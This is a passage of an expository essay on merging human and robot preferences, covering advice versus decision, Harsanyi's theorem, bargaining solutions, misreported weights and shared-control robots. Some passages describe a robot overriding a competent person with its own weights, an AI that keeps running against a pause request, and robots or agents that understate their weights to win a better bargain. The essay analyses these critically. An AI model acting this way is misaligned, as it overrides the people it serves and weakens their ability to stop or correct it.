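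Song and colleagues' result supports only letting an assistant advise a person, not letting it decide for them. Suppose an assistant ranks Alice's routes x₃, x₁, x₂. If it shows her its top two, she can reject its favourite, x₃, and she always takes x₁, the best route. If it drives her by its own ranking, she always ends up on x₃, the worst route, which is worthless to her.

The argument from competition also holds only if the person makes the choice. A doctor can play the drug companies' systems off against each other because each needs to persuade her. A system that could prescribe its sponsor's drug directly would not need to persuade her.

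Milli and colleagues' result supports acting against an order, but only when the robot uses its estimate of the human's weights. At the site with p = 0.55, a robot that correctly used the soldier's weight of 0.7 would leave the soldier about 0.25 better off than obeying would. A robot that used its own weight of 0.6 would always keep the armour back, leaving the soldier about 0.60 worse off than if it had obeyed.

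In practice, the line between advising and acting depends partly on trust. If a robot with w = 0.6 advises the same soldier to enter unprotected, the soldier's regret depends on how likely they are to follow the advice:

| Arrangement | Chance of entering unprotected | Soldier's average regret |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier chooses without advice | 30% | 0.25 |
| The robot advises, trust is 0.2 | 44% | 0.37 |
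| The robot advises, trust is 0.8 | 86% | 0.73 |
| The robot decides and the soldier cannot stop it | 100% | 0.85 |

When the soldier trusts the robot highly, the robot's advice has almost the same effect as letting it decide. A robot that advises by its own weights should therefore tell the soldier what those weights are, so that the soldier knows when to disagree. The results for a robot that acts unless stopped would fall between the first and last rows, depending on how often the soldier noticed in time to stop it.

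A robot needs a separate justification for overriding a human. Milli and colleagues give the example of a car that shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The override there prevents an action that nobody meant to take. A taxi that refuses to endanger a pedestrian is enforcing a limit that protects someone else. Neither case justifies a robot imposing its own weights on a competent adult who is risking only their own health or time.

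A robot designed to protect people's choices may sometimes override them. The robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* would probably let people pause it, unless it calculated that the pause would temporarily take too much power away from others who rely on it. That exception could protect a patient on a ventilator, but a robot with a mistaken model of people's needs might also keep running when they most need it to stop.

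## Merging two sets of weights into one objective

If the recommender's 0.6 comes from a commander with a legitimate say in how the search is run, both the commander's weights and the soldier's should count. The recommender gives one piece of advice at each site, so it needs a single objective. The usual choice is a weighted sum of the two parties' costs, and a theorem from welfare economics shows that, under fairly mild conditions, the merged objective must take this form.

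### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a ranking made on behalf of a whole group should depend on the rankings of its members. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three premises:

- Each party ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average utility of their possible outcomes.
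- The overall ranking also goes by expected utility.
- If every party finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the overall ranking. If at least one of them finds it strictly better, the overall ranking does too. This is the Pareto condition.

There is also an unstated premise, which *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out: all the rankings must use the same probabilities. The conclusion is that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. For two parties with costs instead of utilities,

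merged cost = a × human's cost + b × robot's cost

where a and b are positive.

A coin toss shows why the sum has to be linear. Suppose one plan costs the human nothing and the robot 10, written (0, 10). Another costs (10, 0) and a third (5, 5). Tossing a fair coin between the first two costs each party 5 on average, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the third plan. By the Pareto condition, the merged objective must be indifferent too. Since it also evaluates a gamble by its average cost, its cost for (5, 5) must be halfway between its costs for (0, 10) and (10, 0). The same argument applies to every other mixture, which rules out any nonlinear function. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but later authors have proved the theorem in several ways.

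In the search mission, the theorem restricts the merged weight on health to between 0.6 and 0.7. A recommender with a merged weight of 0.75 would have a threshold of 0.33 and advise using the armour at a site with p = 0.4. Both the soldier and the commander would rather enter that site immediately, so the advice would violate the Pareto condition.

Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject this version of the Pareto condition. The coin toss above always leaves one party with a cost of 10 and the other with none, while the third plan treats them alike. Someone who prefers the third plan for that reason will not accept that the merged objective must be indifferent between the two. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the condition nearly holds, the merged objective is still close to a weighted sum.

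Merging the weights is also harder when the parties discount the future at different rates. Suppose the human multiplies costs by 0.9 for each site ahead and the robot multiplies them by 0.5. If their costs count equally at the first site, then five sites later the human's count about 19 times as much as the robot's. A recommender that reset to equal weights there would depart from its own plan. To stay consistent, it must track how long the mission has run, which is why *Consistent Aggregation* concludes that the merged reward cannot depend on the current state and action alone.

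### Why Pareto-optimal policies minimise a weighted sum

Harsanyi's theorem starts from a ranking of all prospects. A companion result starts from a single policy: if the robot can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy minimises some weighted sum of the parties' expected costs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove it for a machine that serves several principals. They assume that the machine can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow the chosen policy throughout. In terms of costs, the argument goes like this:

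1. Plot each policy as a point, with the human's expected cost x on one axis and the robot's expected cost y on the other.
2. Tossing a coin between two policies gives a point on the straight line between theirs. The set of achievable points therefore contains the whole line between any two of its members, which makes it convex.
3. Take a Pareto-optimal policy at point c. No achievable point can be cheaper than c for both parties. The points that would be cheaper for both form a quadrant below and to the left of c, which is also convex.
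4. A straight line can separate two convex sets that don't overlap. There are therefore numbers a, b and k, with a and b not both zero, such that ax + by is at least k at every achievable point and at most k throughout the quadrant.
5. Neither a nor b can be negative, because the quadrant extends without limit to the left and downwards. A negative a or b would push ax + by above k somewhere in it.
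6. Point c is achievable and is also the corner of the quadrant, so ax + by equals k there. No achievable point has a lower value, so c minimises the weighted sum.

Conversely, any policy that minimises a weighted sum of the two parties' costs is Pareto-optimal if both weights are positive, because a change that helped one party without hurting the other would lower the sum. Critch and Russell also allow a weight of zero, in which case the policy may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, if the robot's costs have zero weight, plans with (human, robot) costs of (3, 5) and (3, 8) tie, although the second is worse for the robot and no better for the human.

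In the three-site mission, two policies are Pareto-optimal without randomisation. The robot's favourite costs the human 7.9 and the robot 8.2, while the human's favourite costs them 7.4 and 9.2. Let the merged objective be the sum of the two costs, weighted by α for the human and 1 − α for the robot. Moving from the robot's favourite to the human's saves the human 0.5 and costs the robot 1.0, so it lowers the merged objective only if 0.5α > 1 − α, or α > 2/3. With equal weights, the robot therefore gets its favourite policy and the human gets no concession. A coin toss between the two policies, with average costs of 7.65 and 8.7, is also Pareto-optimal, but it minimises the merged objective only when α is exactly 2/3, where it ties with both favourites. Adjusting the weights is therefore a poor way to find a compromise between two policies.

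### Equal shares depend on the scale

Taking the average of two sets of weights seems the obvious way to treat the parties equally. The average of 0.7 and 0.6 is 0.65, which gives a threshold of 0.54. But 0.7 and 0.3 are only one way to write the soldier's preferences, since only their ratio affects the soldier's choices. Other ways lead to different averages:

| Convention | Human's weights (health, time) | Robot's weights (health, time) | Average | Merged threshold |
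|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Time counts 1 | 2.33, 1 | 1.50, 1 | 1.92, 1 | 0.52 |
| Health counts 1 | 1, 0.43 | 1, 0.67 | 1, 0.55 | 0.55 |

The human's threshold is 0.43 and the robot's is 0.67 in every row, but at a site with p = 0.53, the armour is recommended only under the second convention. That convention sets the weight on time to 1 by dividing the human's weights by 0.3 and the robot's by 0.4. This increases the human's weights more, so the human's share of the merged objective rises from 50 to 57 percent.

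The effect can be much larger. If an engineer entered the robot's weights as 60 and 40 and left the human's at 0.7 and 0.3, the average would have a threshold of 0.66, and the robot would act almost exactly as it would without the human's weights.

Harsanyi's theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not how to compare the soldier's dread of injury with the commander's impatience, or how much either of them should count. Greaves explains that each party's utility scale comes from that party's ranking alone, so the scales have no common unit, and adding them has no definite meaning until somebody supplies one.

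Peitler and Schlag add further conditions that fix the weights. The most important is anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same if the parties swap preferences. Their rule scores each party's worst alternative as 0 and best as 1, then adds the scores with equal weights. In one version the worst and best are taken only from the options currently available, and in the other from everything that could conceivably be available.

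They motivate the wider range with an example from Pearce. Under the first of two plans, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child lives. The four prefer the first plan. If each child's range includes the possibility of dying, one extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, and the second plan wins. If the range covers only these two plans, each child's preferred plan scores 1 and the other 0, so the first plan wins by four to one.

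The same thing happens at a single site in the search mission. If the soldier and the commander disagree, the narrow rule gives their two options opposite scores of 0 and 1, so the options tie whatever the probability of a threat. Over the eight policies of the three-site mission, the human's costs range from 7.4 to 12.1 and the robot's from 8.2 to 12.8. Scaling by these ranges gives the human a 49 percent share and puts the merged threshold at 0.54. If a planner first deletes the four wasteful policies, which neither party wanted, the ranges shrink to 3.1 for the human and 3.8 for the robot, the human's share rises to 55 percent, and the threshold falls to 0.53.

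Using the wider range avoids this, as long as everybody agrees on what is possible. Peitler and Schlag criticise an earlier rule because a planner could justify nearly any decision by choosing a convenient set of relevant outcomes. Their own rule, which uses the wider range, has a milder form of the same problem. If the soldier's range includes death and the commander's includes only a late finish, an ordinary injury will look small compared with an ordinary delay.

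### Plans that weighted sums miss

Some decisions cannot be randomised. A company may have to install a single layout in a factory, or a regulator may insist that a machine behave the same way every time. The set of achievable points can then have gaps, and the proof above fails at its second step.

Suppose three plans cost the two parties (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). All three are Pareto-optimal. If the first party's cost has weight α and the second's has weight 1 − α, the weighted sums are 10(1 − α), 10α and 6. For any α, at least one of the first two sums is 5 or less, so minimising the weighted sum never selects the third plan. Minimising the cost to the worse-off party does select it, because that cost is 6 under the third plan and 10 under each of the others.

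If the parties toss a coin to choose between the other two plans, each has an expected cost of 5, which is lower than the third plan's 6. Taking turns over many similar missions gives the same average without a coin. In a single decision with serious consequences, though, the loser of the toss bears a cost of 10, so both parties may reasonably prefer a certain cost of 6.

Minimising the worse-off party's cost breaks one of Harsanyi's premises. If the rule is applied to average costs, it ranks a coin toss between (0, 10) and (10, 0) strictly above both plans, which no expected-utility ranking would do. If it is applied to the costs after the toss, it ranks (6, 6) above the toss even when both parties would rather toss the coin. The rule also ignores almost everything that happens to the better-off party. It ranks (6, 6) above (6.1, 0), although the second plan lowers one party's cost by 6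 and raises the other's by only 0.1. The ranking also depends on scale. If the second party's costs were measured in units ten times as large, the three plans would become (0, 1), (10, 0) and (6, 0.6), and the first would rank best instead of the third.

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, use a more careful version of the rule to decide when a robot should hand control to a human operator, who performs better but has to spend effort paying attention. In their example, a robot arm puts small objects in a box with 85 percent success and large ones with 50 percent, while a person operating it remotely manages 95 and 75 percent. The method finds the best achievable value for each objective separately, measures how far a policy falls short of each, and divides each shortfall by a range. It then minimises the larger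 weighted shortfall, plus a tiny multiple of the sum of both to break ties. With a weight of 0.8 on performance and 0.2 on effort, the robot asks for the operator's full attention when both objects are on the table, but stops trying to keep it once only the small one is left.

In Fu and Topcu's setting, this method can choose points along a straight edge of the Pareto front, where a weighted sum jumps from corner to corner. In the three-site mission, with equal weights, it would send the armour to the middle site half the time, a compromise between the soldier and the commander that no setting of α singles out. Fu and Topcu give a different reason for choosing the method, which is that weighted sums can find only policies on the convex part of the front. But their policies may randomise, so before the task is complete their achievable set is convex and that limitation does not apply.

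### One target for two pairs of hands

Engineers use a weighted sum when a person and a robot move the same object. Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*, where pHRI stands for physical human-robot interaction, start from the kind of linear-quadratic game in which each agent counts tracking error and effort. Instead of looking for a Nash equilibrium, they have the two agents jointly minimise

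J = αJ_h + (1 − α)J_r

where α lies strictly between 0 and 1. This turns the game into an ordinary control problem with one cost function, so the controller solves a single Riccati equation instead of two coupled ones. The solution gives both agents' pushes.

The human and the robot may be aiming for different places. If each counts only the distance to its own target, with weights q_h and q_r, the blended cost has a single agreed target:

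agreed target = [αq_h × human's target + (1 − α)q_r × robot's target] / [αq_h + (1 − α)q_r]

In the simulations, the human's target was 1 metre and the robot's was 0.5 metres. When both agents gave distance the same weight, the agreed target was 0.6 metres at α = 0.2, 0.75 at α = 0.5 and 0.95 at α = 0.9.

The scale problem appears here too. In another simulation, Franceschi and colleagues cut the robot's weight on distance to a tenth of the human's. With α = 0.5, the formula then puts the target at 0.95 metres, very close to where the human wants it. The two targets had similar influence only when α was about 0.1. An operator therefore can't tell from α = 0.5 alone whether the human and the robot have equal influence.

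For comparison, the researchers simulated a Nash controller and a controller in which each agent treated the other's push as a disturbance. With both, the human and the robot kept pushing against each other after the object had stopped. With the blended cost, both pushes fell to zero at the agreed target. Lowering the weight on the robot's effort shifted work from the human to the robot without moving that target, but with the other two controllers it changed where the object stopped.

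Blending does not guarantee that the human benefits. In the simulations, the human's cost was lower than under the other controllers only when α was above about 0.6. The speed-setting example, in which the human wants to go faster and the robot wants to go slower, shows why:

| α | Speed setting x | Human's push | Robot's push | Human's cost | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
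| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 1.23 |

All three rows are Pareto-optimal. But the human's cost is 0.50 with the robot switched off, so when α = 0.2 the human would do better to switch it off.

The human also has to keep to the agreement, even though pushing harder would lower their own cost. Franceschi and colleagues tested the controller on a real robot arm with one trained person, who knew the value of α and how the controllers worked. The person's pushes matched the cooperative model better than the other two models. This shows that a person can learn to cooperate in this way, but not that an untrained worker would.

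Franceschi and colleagues recommend the blended cost when the human leads and a non-cooperative controller when the robot leads, because people would probably not work hard to help a robot reach its own target. In slides on the same work, they say that a cooperative robot with a low α has no real-world application.

### What sets α in practice

Since every value of α gives a Pareto-optimal result, something else has to pick one. Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi (2022), in *Adaptive Impedance Controller for Human-Robot Arbitration based on Cooperative Differential Game Theory*, used the force between the person and the robot, which they interpreted as the person's will to lead or follow. A later controller, which Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi (2023) describe in *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, sets α from the robot's surroundings. It uses fuzzy logic, a set of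 rules for conditions that can be partly true. The rules lower α in four situations:

- The arm is close to a position in which it loses the ability to move in some direction.
- The robot is close to an obstacle.
- The arm is close to the limit of its reach.
- The object is close to its final position, where precision matters.

When α is high, the human leads. When α falls below 0.5, the robot stops cooperating and pulls the object back towards its planned path.

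Five people tried this controller and two others, one that simply followed their hand and one that acted like a spring attached to the planned path. When only the robot had information about a virtual obstacle, people using the hand-following controller hit it, while the other two controllers almost always steered them clear. When only the human knew about the obstacle, two people moved the hand-following robot beyond its safe reach and triggered an emergency stop. When people had to visit a point missing from the robot's plan, the spring controller prevented them from reaching it. The new controller handled all three tasks, but five people are too few to show how widely this result would hold.

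Franceschi and colleagues describe choosing α as the bargaining problem of game theory, but none of their four signals measures what either party gains or loses. The robot leads near an obstacle because it knows where the obstacle is, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to whose costs matter more. In this controller, α therefore mostly reflects who has better information at that moment.

Learning the human's cost function from behaviour doesn't determine α either, because behaviour doesn't fix the function's scale. Doubling the human's cost function in a blend with the robot's costs has the same effect as doubling α relative to 1 − α. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore recover the human's trade-offs, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give them relative to the robot's.

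### Whether the robot is a party at all

The main objection to this approach is that a robot has no welfare. The Pareto condition is persuasive when every party can be made better or worse off. A recommender is no worse off when the soldier ignores its weight of 0.6, so there seems to be no reason to include that weight in the merged objective.

The objection is strongest when a designer chooses the robot's weights freely. Franceschi and colleagues say that the robot's cost function "can be varied at will", but that nobody can impose a cost function on the human. In that case α has no independent meaning. A merged weight of 0.65 can come from a robot with w = 0.6 and equal shares, or from a robot with w = 0.5 and a human share of 75 percent. A manufacturer could advertise the second robot as giving the human three times as much influence as the robot, although the two robots behave identically.

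The best reply is that the robot often represents someone who has interests. In Critch and Russell's account, the principals may be individuals, companies or states, and the machine is only their agent. The right α then depends on whom or what the robot's weights represent.

If the robot's weights represent nobody, the human's values should decide and α should in principle be 1. But at α = 1 the blended cost omits the robot's effort, so a controller like the one above would command unlimited force. Adding electricity and wear to the human's costs, at the rate the human or the owner pays for them, fixes this.

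If the robot's weights are a guess about the human's, α should depend on how reliable the guess is. Suppose weights in the population average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the soldier's own choices give an estimate of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, the best estimate counts the soldier's choices four times as heavily as the population average, so α is 0.8 and the merged weight is 0.68. As the robot sees more choices, α should rise towards 1. The population average is used only to estimate the soldier's weights.

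An employer or commander does have a claim, and α then represents how authority is divided. The parties or their institution should set α openly, in units that both sides understand. Otherwise, a programmer who picks a convenient scale will set it for them. They should also check whether the commander's 0.6 already takes the soldier's view of injuries into account. If it does, blending it with the soldier's 0.7 counts that view twice.

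When the robot represents other people affected by its actions, their number matters in choosing α. Suppose it represents nine residents waiting to return to the town, all with the same weights, and everyone's costs are on a comparable scale. Treating all ten people equally gives the soldier an α of 0.1, whereas α = 0.5 would make the soldier count as much as all nine residents together. The soldier's risk of injury should already appear as a large cost on that scale, so giving the soldier more than an equal share because only the soldier faces that risk, as many people would, could count it twice.

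A legal limit, such as the speed limit for the self-driving taxi, should usually stay outside the sum, with α used only to compare the permitted actions. If breaking the law only adds a finite penalty to the sum, a large enough benefit to the human can outweigh it whenever α is above zero. The industrial safety standards that Franceschi and colleagues cite avoid this by requiring the robot to stop if force or power exceeds a threshold, even if the person wants to continue. Where the law instead sets a rate of exchange, such as an official value for a statistical life, that rate can enter the objective directly as a weight. The parties' shares then apply only to the costs that the law leaves to them.

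## Bargaining over a compromise

A weighted sum requires someone to decide how much each party's costs should count. In bargaining theory, the compromise is instead based on what each party would get if they failed to agree. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the theory its modern form. Its solution, now called the Nash bargaining solution, is different from Nash equilibrium.

A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes the parties can reach by agreement and a disagreement point, which is the outcome if they don't agree. Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine small objects between them and have no money. If they can't agree on a trade, each keeps what he has. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so both can gain from trading. In Nash's solution, Bill hands over four objects and gets three back. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains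 5.

The soldier and the recommender can bargain in the same way over the threshold t for the whole mission, with the recommender acting for a commander whose weight on health is 0.6. Suppose the threat probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that standing orders send the armoured robot to every site if the two fail to agree. The average cost per site is then 3 for the human and 4 for the robot. Agreeing on a threshold t lowers these costs by

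human's gain = 3t − 3.5t²

robot's gain = 4t − 3t²

As before, the human's favourite threshold is 0.43 and the robot's is 0.67. Every threshold from 0.43 to 0.67 is Pareto-optimal, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

### Two solutions

The Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains. In the mission, the product is 12t² − 23t³ + 10.5t⁴, which peaks at exactly t = 0.50.

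Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. That gain is the most the party could get from any agreement the other would still prefer to disagreement. In the mission, the fraction is 95 percent, at a threshold of 0.52.

| Threshold | Human's gain | Share of human's best | Robot's gain | Share of robot's best | Product of gains |
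|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (human's favourite) | 0.643 | 100% | 1.163 | 87% | 0.748 |
| 0.50 (Nash) | 0.625 | 97% | 1.250 | 94% | 0.781 |
| 0.52 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 0.612 | 95% | 1.270 | 95% | 0.778 |
| 0.67 (robot's favourite) | 0.444 | 69% | 1.333 | 100% | 0.593 |

Neither solution depends on the scale of the weights, which was a problem for averages. If an engineer entered the robot's weights as 60 and 40 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot's gain would be 100 times as large at every threshold. The product would also be 100 times as large everywhere, so it would still peak at a threshold of 0.50. The robot's share of its best gain would not change.

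If each party's weights sum to 1, a weighted sum also produces a threshold of 0.50 when the human's costs have a two-thirds share. The Nash solution derives that share from the disagreement point, so nobody has to choose it directly.

### The axiom in dispute

Nash did not start from the product of gains. He listed conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should meet, and proved that only this rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them these names:

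- **Pareto optimality:** the solution is always a Pareto-optimal agreement.
- **Symmetry:** if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the units or the zero point of a party's utility does not change the agreement.
- **Contraction independence:** if some options disappear but the agreed one is still available, the agreement stands.

The proof is short:

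1. Rescale both parties' gains so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). Scale invariance allows this.
2. No achievable pair of gains can now add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1), with only a small chance of the new pair, would have a product above 1.
3. The achievable pairs therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. For this larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality require (1, 1).
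4. Remove the pairs that are not really achievable. Since (1, 1) is still available, contraction independence keeps it as the solution.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept the first three axioms and replaced the fourth with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a party must not end up worse off when new options appear and the other party's best possible gain stays the same.

The Nash solution can leave a party worse off when a new option becomes available. Suppose each party's best possible gain is 100 and the best compromise gives each of them 75. A new plan is then found that gives the first party 100 and the second 70. The product of their gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so the Nash solution switches to the new plan and the second party loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both about 77, by using the new plan 77 percent of the time and the second party's favourite plan otherwise.

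But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can change when an option nobody was going to choose disappears. Suppose a new regulation requires the armour wherever the threat probability is above 0.55. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.52 are both still allowed, and the Nash solution stays at 0.50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky threshold drops from 0.52 to 0.50 because the regulation reduces the robot's best possible gain.

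Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the best outcome a party could get should affect what it does get. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is easier to justify to a soldier, because each side gets 95 percent of the most it could have gotten. The choice of solution hardly matters in this mission, since thresholds of 0.50 and 0.52 give different advice at only about 2 percent of sites.

A third rule, the egalitarian rule, gives both parties equal gains. Kıbrıs explains that under this rule neither party loses when options are added, a stronger guarantee than individual monotonicity. However, the rule is not scale invariant, so an engineer's choice of units would again affect the compromise.

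The symmetry axiom is also questionable when one party is a machine. Nash justified it by assuming that the bargainers are equally skilled. Without symmetry, the remaining three axioms allow a family of rules in which each party's gain is raised to an exponent that represents that party's bargaining power. If the human has twice the robot's bargaining power, the threshold in the mission falls from 0.50 to 0.47. Someone has to set these exponents, which brings back part of the problem that bargaining was supposed to solve.

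The product rule has some support beyond the axioms. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) also derives a solution from a model of the negotiation itself. Kıbrıs describes later work in which two parties take turns making offers, and delay makes any deal less valuable. As the parties become more patient, the deal they reach approaches the Nash solution. This is a reason to expect the product rule to predict what rational bargainers do, but not to think the result is fair.

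### Whoever sets the default shapes the compromise

Now suppose that failing to agree means never using the armour. The average cost per site without an agreement is 3.5 for the human and 3 for the robot, so the gains become

human's gain = 0.5 + 3t − 3.5t²

robot's gain = 4t − 3t² − 1

Changing the default moves the Nash threshold from 0.50 to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky threshold from 0.52 to 0.58, even though nobody's weights have changed. Under the Nash solution, expected injuries rise from 12.5 to about 18 per 100 sites.

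The default matters because it determines how much each side would lose by refusing. Using the armour everywhere corresponds to a threshold of 0, which is closer to the human's favourite than to the robot's, so the human can accept it more easily and can hold out for a lower threshold. Never using the armour corresponds to a threshold of 1, which is closer to the robot's favourite.

The effect is even stronger in the three-site mission, where the parties disagree only about the site with a threat probability of 0.5. If the default is armour everywhere, the armour goes to that site 80 percent of the time under the Nash solution. If the default is no armour, the armour never goes there, and the robot gets its favourite policy. A commander who wants a fast search could therefore change the default in the standing orders without changing the bargaining rule.

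A human who can overrule the robot has no reason to bargain, because the disagreement point is the human's favourite policy and no agreement can improve on that by the human's weights. Kıbrıs's definition of a bargaining problem excludes such cases, since it requires at least one agreement that makes both parties better off. The soldier in the experiments by Bhat and colleagues can overrule the recommender. The recommender can inform or persuade the soldier, but the soldier has nothing to gain by accepting a higher threshold.

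This changes if overruling takes effort. Suppose the attention needed to check and reject the recommender's advice adds an average of 0.1 per site to the soldier's cost, about 4 percent of the total. The soldier would then accept any threshold up to about 0.60 to avoid this effort. Both bargaining solutions give a threshold of 0.52, almost halfway between the two sides' preferred thresholds. A manufacturer can give its robot nearly as much influence by making the override button awkward to use as by setting a favourable default.

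### Why it pays to misreport weights

Nash assumed that each bargainer knows the other's preferences, but people and robots usually don't know each other's. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), for instance, 66 university students negotiated with a small humanoid robot, and each side knew only its own preferences. A robot has to ask for the human's weights or infer them before it can calculate a fair compromise, and the human may have a reason to mislead it.

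If the mission's default is armour everywhere, a soldier whose true weight is 0.7 can claim 0.74. If the robot believes this and reports its own weight honestly, the Nash threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.43, the value the soldier actually prefers most. The claim works because a more cautious soldier would mind the default less, so the soldier seems to have less to gain from a deal. The false claim improves the soldier's outcome by only about 0.02 per site and worsens the robot's by about 0.09.

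The default also affects who can gain most from lying. If the armour is never used when the two fail to agree, the robot is in the stronger position. By reporting a weight of 0.58 instead of 0.6, it can raise the threshold from 0.60 to about 0.66, which is close to the one it prefers.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, found the same incentive among software agents that agree on whatever maximises the product of their gains. An agent does better by understating how much its goal is worth to it, because the rule then gives it less of the work.

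In one of their examples, two agents want to rearrange a set of blocks. Either agent would need 8 moves to reach its goal alone. Together they can reach both goals in 8 moves, so honest agents do 4 each on average and each gains 4. But suppose one agent claims to have an easier goal that it could reach alone in 2 moves. The rule then gives that agent 2 moves and its partner 6. The only arrangement that satisfies both the false goal and the partner's goal happens to satisfy the liar's true goal too, so the liar gains 6 and the partner gains 2.

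An agent can benefit from lying even when the goals conflict and the agents have to toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. In another example, an agent claims that it would also accept a second outcome, which would take less work than its true goal if the agent acted alone, but more work for the pair. The lie raises the agent's chance of winning the toss from 1/2 to 4/7, and the agents never have to carry out the invented alternative.

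A bargainer can also misreport how much it dislikes risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff that the country will charge on European goods, which the country wants to be high. If neither side minds risk, the Nash solution puts the tariff halfway between the two extremes. If the country is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the solution drops to a third of the way up. The country therefore does better by hiding its risk aversion. According to Kıbrıs, Crawford and Varian proved in 1979 that under the Nash rule it is always best to claim as little risk aversion as one's known ranking of riskless outcomes allows. If two parties dividing a single good both do this, they get equal shares.

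Lies don't always cancel out. If both parties understate what a deal is worth to them, there may seem to be no deal worth making. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare this to free riding, where everybody hopes somebody else will do the work.

### What a robot could do about it

One approach is to change the rules of the negotiation. Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider agents that know each other's goals but not what those goals are worth. For example, when two vehicles meet at a narrow bridge, each knows that the other wants to cross but not how long it is willing to wait. Each agent declares a worth, and they then divide the work based on these declarations. If both declare a worth below the cost of acting alone, a strict mechanism ends the negotiation, whereas a tolerant one lets it continue.

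Suppose each goal would cost 6 to reach alone, both together would cost 8, and each is worth 5 to its owner. Neither agent would act alone, but if they split the joint cost equally, each would bear 4 and gain 1. The strict mechanism blocks this deal because both honest declarations are below 6. The tolerant mechanism allows it, but an agent can gain by understating what its goal is worth. If one agent declares 3 instead of 5, it bears only 3 and gains 2, while its honest partner bears 5 and gains nothing. If both declare 3, they cannot cover the cost of 8 and the deal fails.

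When each goal is worth more than it would cost to pursue alone, both mechanisms produce a stable and efficient outcome. Each agent declares the cost of acting alone, and neither benefits from declaring less. But these declarations are false, so a robot could not use them to learn what the human values.

A robot can also learn what people want without asking, by watching them make choices that affect themselves. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) consider a robot that serves several people with different preferences. The people first work for their own benefit. The robot infers their preferences from that work and then acts to increase the sum of everyone's rewards. If people earn a large enough part of the total reward through their own work, each does best by working in line with their true preferences, whatever the others do.

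This fails when people's own work matters too little. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), shows that people then have a reason to distort their demonstrations to influence the robot. It applies Gibbard's theorem about voting, which implies that only trivial rules, such as letting one person choose, are immune to manipulation in that case.

In the search mission, a soldier could pretend to have a weight of 0.74 by acting that way at sites searched without a recommender. The soldier would then use the armour at some sites where they would rather not, and lose an average of about 0.021 per site searched alone. In return, they would gain about 0.018 at each site covered by the negotiated policy. Pretending to have a weight of 0.74 therefore stops benefiting the soldier once they search nearly as many sites alone as under the agreement. A smaller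 exaggeration could still benefit them, because reducing the exaggeration shrinks the loss faster than the gain.

The robot's honesty is easier to check than the human's because its weights are numbers that a designer wrote down or an algorithm learned. An inspector can compare them with the weights it declares during a negotiation. But if only the human can lie, the human gets the better deal. That may be acceptable when a soldier is dealing with a recommender, but it is less acceptable when the robot is protecting someone else's interests.

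### Compromise in working systems

Three recent systems reach compromises by simpler means, without calculating either bargaining solution:

| System | Real people | Simulation | If nobody gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot that discusses who does what | 18 people worked with it | Further tests, with language models playing the human | The task fails |
| Robot that helps carry a load | 20 people judged pictures and videos | All the carrying | The robot eventually follows the human |
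| Agents that divide road space | None | Language models played both sides | Each side gets space in proportion to its traffic |

**The household robot.** Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a robot called MICoBot that can ask for help, refuse a request or suggest splitting a job. To plan who should do each remaining step, it compares

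cost if the robot does it = robot's expected time

cost if the human does it = (α/p) × human's expected time

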